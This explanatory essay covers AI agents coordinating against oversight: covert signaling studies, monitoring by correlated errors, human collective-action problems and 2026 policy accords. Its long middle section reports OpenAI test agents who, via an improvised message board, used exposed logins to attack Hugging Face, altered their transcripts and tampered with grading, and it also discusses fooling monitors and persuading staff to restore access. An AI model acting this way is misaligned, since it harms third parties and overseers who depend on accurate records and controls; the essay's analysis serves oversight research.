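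The one exception was a task whose answers left unusually many choices open, where GPT-5.5 gave the right hidden answer 92 percent of the time when it could write things down first and 46 percent when it couldn't. The other eight models failed without training. With training, a large Qwen model learned to do it, even though Schulz and colleagues rewarded only the final answer. They had supplied the hiding method, so they didn't show that a model would invent one under the same pressure.

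Agents that can hide their messages but not their reasoning could secretly send each other short signals, such as "now" or "don't report this." Debating a complicated plan would also require them to reason about it. They could do some of that reasoning internally, without writing anything, but longer reasoning usually has to go into a model's chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem, and an overseer may be able to read that text.

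This is mildly reassuring, but not enough to rely on. Some newer models refused Karpov's instructions, and a refusal doesn't show whether a model could have followed them. In 6 of 644 trials, GPT-5.2 wrote that it wouldn't hide anything and then partly did. The models also had no tools, and *Tool Use Enables Undetectable Steganography in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) finds that a lack of expertise in cryptography no longer prevents agents with ordinary tools from communicating covertly.

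Agents may not need to know in advance who their allies are. Kaushik, Sivaprasad and colleagues (2026) found in *Who Else Is In?* that agents running on some models could identify a willing partner on a monitored public channel, often without the monitor flagging them.

### Leveling what nobody can point to

The people in Lee's camp had all seen the same ox and could discuss it with anyone. They had what Motwani and colleagues call common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows something, everyone knows that the others know it, and so on. This makes it much easier to act together, because nobody has to wonder whether the rest will join in.

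Hidden messages can give agents common knowledge of their plan while each overseer has at most a private suspicion. Suppose an engineer tells her colleagues that a monitor has flagged an agent's message. The message looks to them like an ordinary status report, and they know that eleven in twelve flags are false alarms. Even if she is right, she may not be able to persuade them to act.

But the ǃKung could see that a hunter had killed a large animal without knowing what he was thinking. A bloc of AI agents also has to act eventually, and people can watch for that. Suppose a company plants errors in some work and two AI reviewers each miss 10 percent of them. If the reviewers err independently, both should miss the same error about 1 percent of the time. If they both miss the same 8 percent, something connects their mistakes, though it could be a shared blind spot rather than a plan. The company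 can see this pattern without decoding anything, and its staff can all look at the same figures. This method also works against tacit coordination.

Monitoring doesn't work if the agents behave well until a moment that matters. It is also difficult when the agents belong to several companies, since each company sees only its own part. *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* (2026) treats the ability to collude secretly as established and detection under realistic access as the open problem. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Multi-Agent Oversight and Control*, which lists research the foundation wants to fund, warns that oversight designed for single agents may not scale to large populations.

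### Is hidden signaling the main danger?

The argument for worrying most about hidden signals is that more monitoring may not help. People who fail to read an open channel can hire more readers or use software, but when D is 0, even a perfect reader can only guess. *Tool Use Enables Undetectable Steganography* defends a version of this view called the strategic confinement hypothesis, which assumes that capable agents can build covert channels that survive monitoring.

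The argument for worrying more about open channels is that they are much easier to use. Agents don't have to agree on a code, and they can discuss a plan at length. As the 2026 survey points out, covert coordination doesn't require steganography. OpenAI's message board supports this argument. So does the experiment in which Ozer and colleagues told agents not to discuss their tasks, and some did so in the team chat.

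Motwani and colleagues' account of incentives helps connect the two views. Suppose agents earn 10 for honest work, colluding adds 3, and getting caught takes away 5. If overseers catch all open collusion, it earns only 8, so honest work is better. Collusion that nobody detects earns 13. If overseers catch collusion with probability d, it earns 13 − 5d on average, which is more than honest work earns whenever d is below 60 percent. But colluding openly on a channel that nobody reads also earns 13, so agents have little reason to hide their messages until somebody starts reading them.

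For now, unwatched open channels are probably a bigger danger than hidden ones, so overseers' time is better spent reading them. As monitoring improves, agents will have more to gain from hiding their coordination, especially if developers use a monitor's verdicts in training, because a model can then earn reward by fooling the monitor instead of behaving well. Developers can reduce this pressure by keeping at least one monitor out of training and using it only to check the results.

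## What happened when OpenAI's agents organized themselves in 2026?

In July 2026, about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents spent several days coordinating on a channel that people could have read but mostly didn't. OpenAI had given them separate tasks and meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

Two reports on the attack came out on August 26, one of them by OpenAI. The other, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), is by Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They examined over 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent each other. They also had about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and chain of thought.

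### From a note to a message board

According to OpenAI, its agents began leaving each other notes in May, while it was still training them. On May 12, an agent needed a file that it couldn't reach. It guessed that another agent might have the file, so it left a note requesting it in a store of software packages that all the agents used. The next day, other agents found such notes and started adding their own. OpenAI had given all the agents the same login, so they didn't have to break into anything.

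Around May 26, a team at OpenAI saw an agent using the message board. On June 27, security staff traced an alert to a test in which agents were using the store as a message board, but the staff on call advised that the test didn't need to stop. The agents then used the store so heavily that it went down on July 4. On July 6, OpenAI switched to a fresh copy of the store, which erased all the messages.

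OpenAI admits that the leaders handling incidents didn't know about the board at that point and didn't realize how significant it was that agents were talking to each other. So some people had seen what the agents were doing, but they hadn't told everyone who needed to know.

Agents started using message boards again after the old messages were erased. The model behind most of this later activity had been in training while the old board existed. On July 7, OpenAI restarted its tests with tens of thousands of agents, and by the next afternoon some of them had a new board. About five hours later, an agent that didn't know about that board started another, which soon became much more popular.

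The founder called itself PHASEONE10841, after its task. It had concluded that the task was impossible, and it asked for ideas in its first message. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. One wrote in its chain of thought, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board." The founder thought that many agents had discovered messaging at the same time and didn't seem to realize that it had given them the idea.

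Gavrilets and colleagues found in simulations that a strong alliance can appear suddenly once group members notice more of each other's fights. The board may have had a similar effect, since any agent that found it could see what hundreds of others were struggling with.

### Who joined

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each had to break into a piece of software using one particular flaw and prove it by retrieving a hidden string called a flag. Some tasks were unintentionally impossible because the flaw didn't let anyone in.

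OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. The longer OpenAI let agents work, the more likely they were to join.

About 95 percent of the agents involved in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work well with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use, although OpenAI had switched off some of its safeguards for the test. The group therefore included two different models, though both came from OpenAI. Without knowing how many agents of each kind came across the board, we can't tell whether one model was more likely to join.

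OpenAI's training probably contributed. The company had rewarded models for collaborating through an official tool, and it believes this taught them to improvise channels when the tool wasn't available. In one of the research model's training runs, the overall rate of unauthorized communication stayed about the same, but the more serious kinds, such as passing on data, became much more common. This fits the idea that training can leave agents with a habit of helping each other. But the evidence comes only from OpenAI, because the outside investigators had agreed with the company not to look into how the behavior arose.

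### Fooling a check that didn't exist

Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. They could have passed by submitting those flags. But they had read the paper that introduced ExploitGym, which led them to believe that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that hadn't used the intended flaw. Hundreds of agents spent days trying to fool such a scorer, though OpenAI wasn't using one.

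They called an agent "poisoned" if it had already seen its own flag, because they expected the scorer to find this in its transcript. To get around this, they worked on replacing the software with a version that was easier to break into, altering the transcripts, and tampering with the grading.

The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this work. On July 9, the founder asked whether anyone had a login for the site, where it hoped to find useful data. The next day, another agent found logins that users had accidentally exposed. Early on July 11, the same agent found a way to get private information out of Hugging Face's computers. After a second agent confirmed the method and posted it, hundreds of others stopped what they were doing and joined in. By that afternoon, most of the traffic on the board was about the attack.

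Wijk and colleagues counted 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began. Over 90 percent of them joined the attack, although some may have taken part only briefly.

The attack lost most of its force at about 01:30 on July 12, when a large share of the agents suddenly stopped running, including all eleven that the investigators identified as the attack's most important coordinators. Something outside the group probably ended their runs, but Wijk and colleagues don't know what. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on July 13. One of them guessed that the service was overloaded and decided to wait.

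On July 20, a week after the attack ended, OpenAI first found evidence that its own agents might be responsible. The people in charge of the agents didn't know there was a group, so this isn't a case of people leveling one.

### How 1,200 agents divided the work

Coordination gets harder as a coalition grows. A group of 1,200 agents would need 719,400 separate agreements if every pair had to make one. With a shared board, each agent only has to read and post in one place. But the board soon became so crowded that just listing its contents was a burden, and the agents had to organize it.

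About ten hours after the first message, a new agent arrived with the same task as the founder and a much larger budget, so it could work for longer. It called itself PHASEONE[big] (the investigators replaced part of its name with "big"). The founder sent it a file of notes and let it take over the research, though nobody had put either agent in charge.

The successor decided to delegate. It sent hundreds of assignments to other agents, and many of those agents passed parts of their work on to others. Wijk and colleagues estimate that it sent about 20 percent of all assignments on July 9. By July 11, its share had fallen to about 5 percent, as other agents took charge of the attack on Hugging Face. In a random sample of 30 agents, 9 had received work that could be traced back to the successor.

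The successor had no way to punish an agent that ignored it. Its influence depended on other agents usually finding its suggestions worth following. The group could also carry on under new coordinators, at least until so many of them stopped at once.

The agents developed rules as they went along. An agent could become the "owner" of a shared file or project, post HOLD to stop others from changing it, or post VETO to block a plan. In one case, a file went missing and its owner didn't answer. A teammate had a backup but hesitated to use it because only the owner was supposed to make changes. The teammate looked up how long another agent had waited in a similar situation, announced a countdown, and restored the file when nobody objected. The owner later thanked it.

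Sometimes the rules had little effect. One agent announced a riskier plan, gave the others about 40 seconds to veto it, and went ahead when nobody replied in time. Other agents ignored holds or overwrote each other's work. One found that somebody had changed a program it was about to run, suspected a reckless or malicious agent, and rushed to change it back.

The agents also had to work out which messages to trust. On July 13, an agent admitted that it had accidentally posted under another agent's name and set off an action that nobody wanted. Within about half an hour, agents began adding cryptographic signatures to important messages so that others could check who had sent them. By the end of the day, 19 agents had published keys for this and sent 429 signed messages. At least one agent seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

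Useful ideas could fail at first and catch on later. An agent set up a personal mailbox on July 9, but nobody ever wrote to it. Another agent apparently came up with the same idea the next day, and others copied it. Wijk and colleagues also saw that agents who arrived after July 13 rediscovered the board and adopted the practice of signing messages, even though they hadn't been there for the mistake that led to that practice.

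### Agents that risked their own tasks

Some of the group's experiments could end an agent's run or cause the agent to fail its own task. For example, agents tried to learn how the scorer worked, but it ran only after an agent had submitted its answer and stopped. A few agents arranged for information to reach the board after they had stopped, even though this couldn't help them and a mistake could make them fail.

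The successor gave some agents the job of recruiting volunteers. These recruiters looked for agents with little budget left, and they could be pushy. One agent, KAM1196A, promised to take part in a risky experiment and then tried to put it off for two hours. Another agent told KAM1196A that it was poisoned anyway, that the results would save hundreds, and that it should keep its promise. KAM1196A wrote that its gut was against it, "Yet continuity and fairness says go," and it appears to have gone ahead.

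In another case, an agent volunteered to trigger a crash that it might not recover from. It announced the experiment and never came back. Over the next ten minutes, the other agents expressed growing concern, then warned everyone not to repeat the experiment.

This looks like strong loyalty, but an agent that expects to fail has little to lose. Suppose it thinks it has a 2 percent chance of passing, and that the experiment would end its run but raise the chances of 300 other agents by one percentage point each. It gives up 0.02 passes and the others gain 3. If w is how much it values another agent's pass compared with its own, the experiment is worthwhile when:

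3w > 0.02

So w only has to be more than about 0.007, and an agent that cared even 1 percent as much about the others as about itself would volunteer. An agent that thought it had a 60 percent chance of passing would volunteer only if w were above 0.2, so the recruiters were approaching the agents who needed the least persuading.

The case of an agent called EARLY[big] is more striking because it still had a very large budget. It worried that it was giving up its chance, but the others urged it on, and it concluded that its prospects were already close to zero because it was poisoned. That was a sad mistake, because a poisoned agent knew its flag and could have passed just by submitting it.

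Agents could also put their own tasks first. The agent that came up with the idea of reporting on the scorer planned an ambitious version of the experiment for the end of its own run. It decided the risk to its task was too high and deleted the program minutes before submitting.

### What did the attackers want?

Wijk and colleagues had AI systems read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack during the busiest hour and tag each agent with every reason it gave.

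| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or logins | 66 |
| Seeing what they could find | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a share of the work | 25 |
| Resetting the software they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping peers or the group | 21 |

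Only 21 acted even partly to help others, while nearly all wanted something that could help them pass. This suggests that the attack depended more on overlapping interests than on loyalty. Each agent wanted to pass its own task, much as each copy at the parcel company wanted more deliveries from its own depot. But while those copies were competing for one van, any way to fool the scorer would work for every agent, so an agent that found one lost nothing by sharing it.

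That may also explain why the investigators saw no free riding, in which an agent would work only on its own task while encouraging others to do the work that everybody needed. A small fraction of agents focused on their own tasks, and agents generally preferred work that helped them personally. But Wijk and colleagues didn't notice any that tried to exploit the others, and very few asked for anything in return for their help. One exception offered to watch over another agent's files if that agent would do the same.

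Still, self-interest doesn't explain all of the agents' behavior. Agents near the end of their runs passed on what they knew, and some built tools for tasks they didn't have. Several called this altruistic. The 21 percent figure also comes from a single hour of the attack, when hundreds of agents were rushing to exploit a new discovery. The share might have been higher among agents that volunteered for risky experiments.

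### The agents that held back

Many of the agents understood that attacking Hugging Face wasn't part of their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but this rarely changed what they did. One agent acknowledged that the attack was out of bounds but reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." In the experiment by Ozer and colleagues, some agents likewise treated a cheating teammate as evidence of what was normal.

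One agent worked out that another was probably behind some malicious files on Hugging Face and decided to stay away. Another found that it could delete or restart some of the company's machines and chose not to, though it kept using logins it had no right to use.

The group could also restrain its members. An agent that had got into an email account wanted to write to a researcher and ask for access to some private data, but it first asked the board for consent. Another agent vetoed the plan because it would mean manipulating a real person, and the first agent obeyed. The agent that objected was the same one that had found the Hugging Face logins and the first way in. It had some limits, but they were much looser than the people at OpenAI would have wanted.

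Reporting the others would have been a stronger form of defection than refusing to join. Wijk and colleagues searched all their transcripts for agents that had thought about alerting a person. They found between three and six, fewer than one in 200, and none of them did so.

One agent decided that reporting some exposed logins wasn't its job. Others thought they had no way to reach anyone and didn't look for one. Some took their concerns to the board instead, as if it were the proper authority. One saw a private key in some records and asked the other agents for urgent containment.

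This is much less reporting than in Ozer and colleagues' experiment. But most of the agents that reported a teammate in that experiment ran on Claude models, which hadn't cheated themselves, and all of them had to write a final report that a person might read. The agents at OpenAI would have had to find someone to tell, and many would also have been reporting themselves. Their silence left OpenAI without an informant in a group of about 1,200, though it doesn't prove that they were loyal to the group.

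### Was it a coalition against oversight?

The agents certainly formed a coalition, since they coordinated their actions toward an outcome they all favored. They also colluded, breaking the test's rules to get a better score and harming both OpenAI, which needed accurate scores, and Hugging Face.

It is less clear whether it was an AI bloc, a coalition acting against the oversight it is under. The agents do not seem to have been trying to escape from people. In every case the investigators saw in which agents discussed altering their transcripts, they wanted to fool the automated scorer. Wijk and colleagues found that agents often thought about getting past automated security checks, but only rarely and weakly about hiding from humans. The agents didn't try to disguise their chains of thought, which is why the investigators could learn so much from them.

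But oversight includes being able to see and judge what agents do, and people were relying on the test and its records for that. At least 20 percent of the agents in the transcripts were clearly interested in altering their records. About 7 percent succeeded in places, mostly as small, obvious experiments. The agents intended the false entries for a machine, but a person reading the same transcript would also have seen them.

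OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see, but Wijk and colleagues found false entries in the transcripts that OpenAI gave them. Both reports could be right if OpenAI's graders and monitors use a different record, but then it matters a great deal which record investigators receive.

Some of the agents' deception could also have misled people at Hugging Face. One agent proposed a malicious change to the company's private code and called it a temporary diagnostic. Another considered keeping a method off the board, partly because it worried the service might be fixed.

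The agents were therefore a bloc in a limited sense. They acted together against one of the ways people were judging them, but they did not seem to care much about people either way and had no apparent plan to stay in existence or gain power after the test. This is reassuring about their motives, but less so about what such a group could do, because nearly everything it built would be just as useful to agents that did want to deceive people.

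### Warning or freak event?

Cotra wrote after the investigation that, in her personal view, the July agents' behavior felt more than halfway from the cheating known six months earlier to a full AI takeover. She expected that agents could probably run secretly inside an AI company within another six months. In her scenario, such agents could recruit newer models, weaken the systems meant to detect them, and gradually gain control of the company as it handed more of its work to AI. She accepted that the July agents hadn't tried very hard to hide, but thought they easily could have if they had been trying to fool people instead of a scorer.

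Skeptics think the agents were simply trying very hard to complete a task, and that sending messages and hiding evidence happened to be useful. Some blame the test, which told agents to hack and gave many of them nothing they could legitimately hack. OpenAI calls the incident an outlier caused by an unusual combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from peers. It also reports that agents' tendency to break into infrastructure during the test can drop more than a hundredfold when they have the instructions and setup of its public products.

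That would be a big improvement, but it might not be enough for a large group. Suppose 5 percent of agents would break into something without those precautions, and 0.05 percent would with them. In a group of 20,000 agents, 10 would still do it. On July 11, one agent's discovery drew in hundreds of others.

The incident also does not look like a complete outlier, because agents had been building message boards since May. Wijk and colleagues note that agents from other companies have improvised them too, and cite an incident report by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. On July 19, agents running on a different OpenAI model found tools and keys that the earlier agents had left behind, and used them to regain control of the store where the board had been.

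The skeptics' explanation, that the agents were trying hard to complete their tasks, accounts well for why they started cheating. It is less clear that it explains why some of them gave up on their own tasks for the sake of the others. Cotra's scenario, however, requires agents to keep a shared aim for months, across several generations of models, while hiding it from people. The July agents kept theirs for days and didn't need to hide it from anyone who looked. The best way to settle the disagreement would be to find out whether the same model would cooperate as readily toward a worse goal, but the investigators and OpenAI had agreed to leave that question out of the inquiry.

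### How far can we trust the investigation?

OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions. OpenAI set the investigation period as June 26 to July 13, which left out the first message boards and the later attack on OpenAI's systems. Nearly all the transcripts dated from July 7 or later. The investigators couldn't run the research model, so they couldn't test how it would have behaved in different conditions.

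OpenAI could also remove anything that wasn't already public. It let the investigators quote only thirty passages from the agents' chains of thought, and they had to paraphrase the rest. The investigators state that OpenAI cut nothing else important to their conclusions, except where noted.

Critics have argued that an inquiry on these terms shouldn't be called independent, especially since OpenAI decides whether to invite the same people back. The investigators took no payment, though they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They say they worried that a harsh report could discourage other companies from admitting outside investigators, and that this affected how they handled the drafting and redactions. They stand by their conclusions. The critics are right about the terms, but without this inquiry the only account of what OpenAI's agents did would be the company's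 own.

OpenAI gave the investigators more access as the work went on. It had planned a single two-day visit, for which it provided about 285 transcripts containing only around 30 percent of the relevant activity. It then invited the investigators back twice. They learned that agents had succeeded in altering their own records only on the third visit, when they had a nearly complete set of transcripts, so the inquiry would have missed this if it had ended on schedule.

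The investigation's biggest weakness may be that AI systems read most of the transcripts. Many transcripts were millions of words or word fragments long, so the investigators gave them to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. Those agents made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, and they often sided with the agent they were reading about. One described the disguised change to Hugging Face's code without making clear that the change was malicious. A second AI reviewer suggested the first might have been too harsh, because the agent had approval from the board.

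Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that their AI assistants were lying, but they aren't confident that they would have noticed. Their investigation of agents that helped each other therefore ran into the problem of similar models overseeing each other. Having another company's model repeat some of the work would have been a useful check.

The weakness matters more for some findings than for others. The size of the group is fairly secure, because the investigators had the messages and could trace 99 of 100 randomly chosen ones to agents in their transcripts. The motives are less certain, since nobody had time to check the tags carefully. Findings that something didn't happen are also shaky, because a search can miss things, as the search for altered records missed the founder's. Even so, reporting would look common only if the search for agents that considered alerting a person had missed hundreds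 of them.

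## Can people hold together against a bloc of AI agents?

People facing a bloc of AI agents may find it hard to stay united, because they work for rival companies and live under rival governments. Leveling, in which a group unites to restrain an upstart, works only if the upstart can't win over enough of the others. An AI bloc might not need to win people over, since many would have their own reasons to keep its agents running.

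### Everyone gains if everyone stops

Suppose ten companies use agents that belong to a bloc. Each company earns 5 from its agents, but its use also strengthens the bloc, which harms each of the ten companies by 1. If all ten use the agents, each earns 5 and suffers 10 in harm, for a total of −5. If all ten stop, each ends up with 0. But a company that stops alone earns nothing and still suffers 9 in harm from the others' use, so it ends up with −9. Whatever the others do, a company is better off by 4 if it keeps using the agents.

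This is a collective action problem. Everybody would benefit from acting together, but each does better by leaving it to the others. The ǃKung had less trouble with this because insulting a hunter's meat takes hardly any effort, whereas a company that gives up a useful agent may lose customers.

The companies can change this result by fining anyone who uses the agents. With a fine above 4, each company does better by stopping, but if only half of the users are caught, the fine has to be above 8. Someone also has to catch them, and each company may prefer to leave that to the others as well.

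AI developers face a similar problem when they consider slowing down. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that by July developers were coming to agree that progress might soon have to slow, but that no company could risk slowing down alone.

### How one person can hold back a hundred

In the example, a company keeps using its agents no matter how many others stop. In practice, how much it loses by stopping often depends on how many others stop too. If it stops alone, it may lose customers to nine competitors, but if eight of them also stop, it can lose customers only to the one that remains. So it might be willing to stop once enough of the others have.

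The sociologist Mark Granovetter analyzed choices like this in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). A person's threshold is the number or share of others who must act before that person will. His examples include riots, and the same reasoning applies to deciding whether to join a boycott.

Imagine 100 people with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with a threshold of 0 acts without waiting for anybody. The person with a threshold of 1 then joins, and once two people are acting, the person with a threshold of 2 does too. This continues until all 100 have joined.

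Now suppose the person with a threshold of 1 has a threshold of 2. The person with a threshold of 0 still acts, but everyone else is waiting for at least two people, so nobody joins. The average threshold rises only from 49.5 to 49.51, but the number of people who act falls from 100 to 1. Someone watching might conclude that the other 99 don't care, even though all of them would have joined if one more person had acted early.

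A bloc that wanted to keep people from uniting might therefore need to influence only one of them, if it knew which one. Real groups are probably less fragile than this. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a little randomness in individuals' behavior can make the outcome depend less on who is in the group. Suppose each of the 99 people has a 1 percent chance per day of acting without waiting for others. The chance that at least one does so is 63 percent on the first day and over 99 percent within five days. As long as that person keeps going, the two people with a threshold of 2 will join, and then the rest will follow. But AI agents can join together much faster than that. In July 2026, hundreds of them joined the attack on Hugging Face within hours.

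People can also avoid waiting for each other by agreeing in advance. If each of six companies will stop only when the other five do, none will stop first, but all six can promise to stop on the same day. Each then has to know whether the others kept the promise.

Alaga and Schuett worked out such an arrangement for AI developers in *Coordinated pausing*. When a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer pauses some of its work and the other developers pause related work. They resume only when they have taken adequate precautions. Alaga and Schuett considered several ways to enforce this, including public pressure, an agreement among developers, a shared auditor and a legal requirement. A shared auditor would help with trust because the same people would see what every developer was doing.

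### What people can still withhold

Even people who stay united need a way to stop a bloc. AI agents depend on several things that people mostly control. The speeds in this table are rough and apply only if whoever has control already knows about the problem.

| What people can withhold | Who controls it | How fast it works | How copies elsewhere could escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Chip makers, data center owners, companies that rent out computers | Minutes to switch computers off, months or years to limit new chips | By running on someone else's computers |
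| Electricity | Data center owners and power companies | Minutes, or longer if the site has its own generators | By running at another site |
| Access to accounts and networks | The company running the agents and every service they use | Minutes | By using a service that hasn't shut them out |
| Money | Customers, investors and banks | Days for payments, months for investment | By finding someone else to pay |
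| Legal permission | Governments and courts | Days to months | By running in another country, or where people ignore the law |

People can withhold access from agents without doing much damage to anything else. Hugging Face did so in July, before OpenAI knew that the agents were its own. But agents can easily regain access if people overlook something, such as the keys that let later agents back into OpenAI's software store.

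Withholding computing power is more drastic, because a copy can't run without a computer. It is harder across borders, since people can rent computers abroad as well as buy them. The United States has had this problem limiting China's access to advanced chips. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that on November 16 the Commerce Department took steps to restrict Chinese access to chips in overseas data centers too. A bloc of agents could also rent computers abroad, perhaps under the name of an ordinary customer.

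Governments have also shown that they can take a leading model off the market. Fortune (2026) reports that export controls made Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 completely unavailable for several weeks. OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and divide it into restricted tiers after officials found it had similar capabilities. In both cases, a company controlled the model and obeyed. An agent already running without permission won't stop just because its permission has expired, so officials would still have to find the computer it runs on.

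Copies in other places weaken all five of these controls. Suppose a bloc runs in ten data centers and each owner is 90 percent likely to shut down the agents there when asked. If the owners decide independently, the chance that all ten will do so is only 35 percent, and one remaining site may be enough for the bloc to start again. A model whose weights exist in only one or two places is much easier to shut down, so a company that prevents its weights from leaking also keeps the other controls useful.

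### Will people keep this leverage?

People can lose leverage without anyone taking it from them. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit and colleagues argue that even incremental progress in AI could erode people's influence to the point of existential catastrophe. Economies and governments serve people's interests partly because they need people as workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI systems can do more of what people do, companies and states have less reason to care what people want.

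Suppose a government gets 90 percent of its revenue from taxing people's work. If a third of workers go on strike, it loses 30 percent of its revenue, so it will probably negotiate. If AI does so much of the work that only 10 percent of revenue comes from taxing people's work, the same strike costs the government about 3 percent, and it can wait for the strike to end.

Losses in one area can also lead to losses in another. A company that has replaced most of its workers can spend some of the savings on lobbying for laws that make it easier to replace the rest. Nobody has to intend the overall result, and each step may look sensible to the people who take it.

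Gradual loss of control would make leveling difficult because there might be no upstart to act against. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes it as a risk that involves many agents and has no single defining event. In its model, AI spreads through the economy, people lose their jobs, and eventually they can't afford basic necessities. The ǃKung could respond when a hunter came home from a big kill, but people who lose a percent or two of their influence each year might never agree that it is time to respond. Those with high thresholds would then keep waiting. A bloc that could keep the same aims for years would face weaker opposition the longer it waited to act.

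But people's influence doesn't come only from their work. Retired people have plenty of political power in many countries because they vote and own property. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that governments respect votes and property partly because they still need the population as a whole. Retired people also live among workers who expect to retire and want the rules to last.

Another objection is that the people who are still needed might gain leverage. If a data center runs almost by itself but needs five technicians to replace broken parts, those five could shut it down by staying home. But their leverage doesn't do much for everyone else, and five people are easier to replace or win over than five thousand.

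A third difficulty is that AI might not keep improving while society deteriorated. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) examines Kulveit and colleagues' scenario and one by Kasirzadeh, and finds that such accounts assume uninterrupted technological progress. But mass unemployment could leave companies with too few customers or bring to power governments that restrict AI. Either effect might stop the process, though possibly only after many people had been hurt.

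These objections make the decline in people's leverage look less automatic, but they don't show that it is safe. A government could slow the decline by passing laws while it still depends on its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues themselves think people could avoid the outcome, but only with substantial effort, including international coordination and comprehensive regulation.

### Could a bloc recruit people?

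A bloc would need much less strength of its own if some people helped it, and many people could have ordinary reasons to help. An engineer's bonus may depend on the agents' output, and a company may defend agents it has built its business around.

AI can also be very persuasive. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI changed people's attitudes more than laypeople or elite competitive debaters did. They also tested 19 professional canvassers from a firm in the United Kingdom, who had each had a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers. The canvassers moved attitudes by 6.9 percentage points, and AI moved attitudes 5.9 points further (95 percent confidence interval 4.3 to 7.5).

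The same study measured charity donations to see whether AI could change what people did as well as what they thought. Canvassers raised donations by 6.6 points compared with a control group. The AI's effect was much larger, with a confidence interval of 16.6 to 26.0 points. Afterwards, people rated their conversation partner on seven ways of encouraging a donation, such as giving facts about the issue, stirring emotions or making them expect to regret saying no. They rated AI higher on all seven.

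These results are impressive, but they come from written conversations, and canvassers may be better in person. It is also easier to persuade someone to give to charity than to help AI agents evade their overseers, since most people approve of charity and donating doesn't put their jobs at risk. So the study shows that AI is good at persuading people, but not that it could persuade them to help agents evade oversight.

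A bloc might need only one human helper with the right permissions. Suppose fifty employees can each restore an agent's access, and an agent has a 2 percent chance of persuading any one of them. If it tries them all, it has a 64 percent chance of persuading at least one. The company can reduce the risk by requiring two people to agree. If any two of the fifty can approve the request, the agent's chance falls to 26 percent. If the company divides them into 25 fixed pairs and both members of a pair must agree, it falls to 1 percent.

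Asking fifty people for help would also be dangerous for the bloc, because any of them could report it. If each has a 10 percent chance of doing so, the chance that nobody does is about half a percent. For this reason, people may be much harder to recruit than other agents. Hardly any of the agents in the July group even considered alerting a person.

That protection fails if people don't know what they are helping with. An agent could make an ordinary-looking request for access without mentioning other agents. In July, only another agent's veto stopped one agent from asking a researcher for access to private data. Companies can't count on such vetoes, so staff need to check unusual requests even when the explanation sounds reasonable.

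### What people agreed to in 2026

The events of 2026 gave people several chances to coordinate, but people move slowly compared with AI agents, as Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, has pointed out. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* likens political institutions to Treebeard, a tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello to another tree.

On July 28, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier." thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* counted 1,224 signatures, and the programmer Simon Willison later reported 1,324. The signers included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The letter asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace of automated AI development, but it didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international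 coordination to pace automated research* says the letter argues that no company or country can slow things down alone.

A public letter can help with the threshold problem, since people who were waiting for others to act can now see that over a thousand have signed. But signing is much easier than refusing to work on a model, so someone willing to sign may still have a high threshold for doing more.

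In September, Amodei went further and proposed three steps: placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of development across the industry, and cooperating internationally. He committed Anthropic to the first step without waiting for its rivals, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it. *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, reports that Altman and Elon Musk both endorsed a slowdown. President Trump dismissed the claim that AI could take over the world and said that the United States couldn't let China take the lead. A cascade is supposed to start with a promise like Altman's, but his covered only evaluators and didn't require anyone to slow down.

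On September 29, Trump and executives of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is the administration's preferred term for AI. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, it asks each company for four layers of oversight:

- technical controls that monitor its models and keep them from getting into computer systems in unintended ways
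- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives their reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems

The accord is voluntary and doesn't set up a common auditor or a single way of testing, although the companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes that Trump described the approach as "self-policing." In October he also created a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy, with a report due in 120 days, around the start of February.

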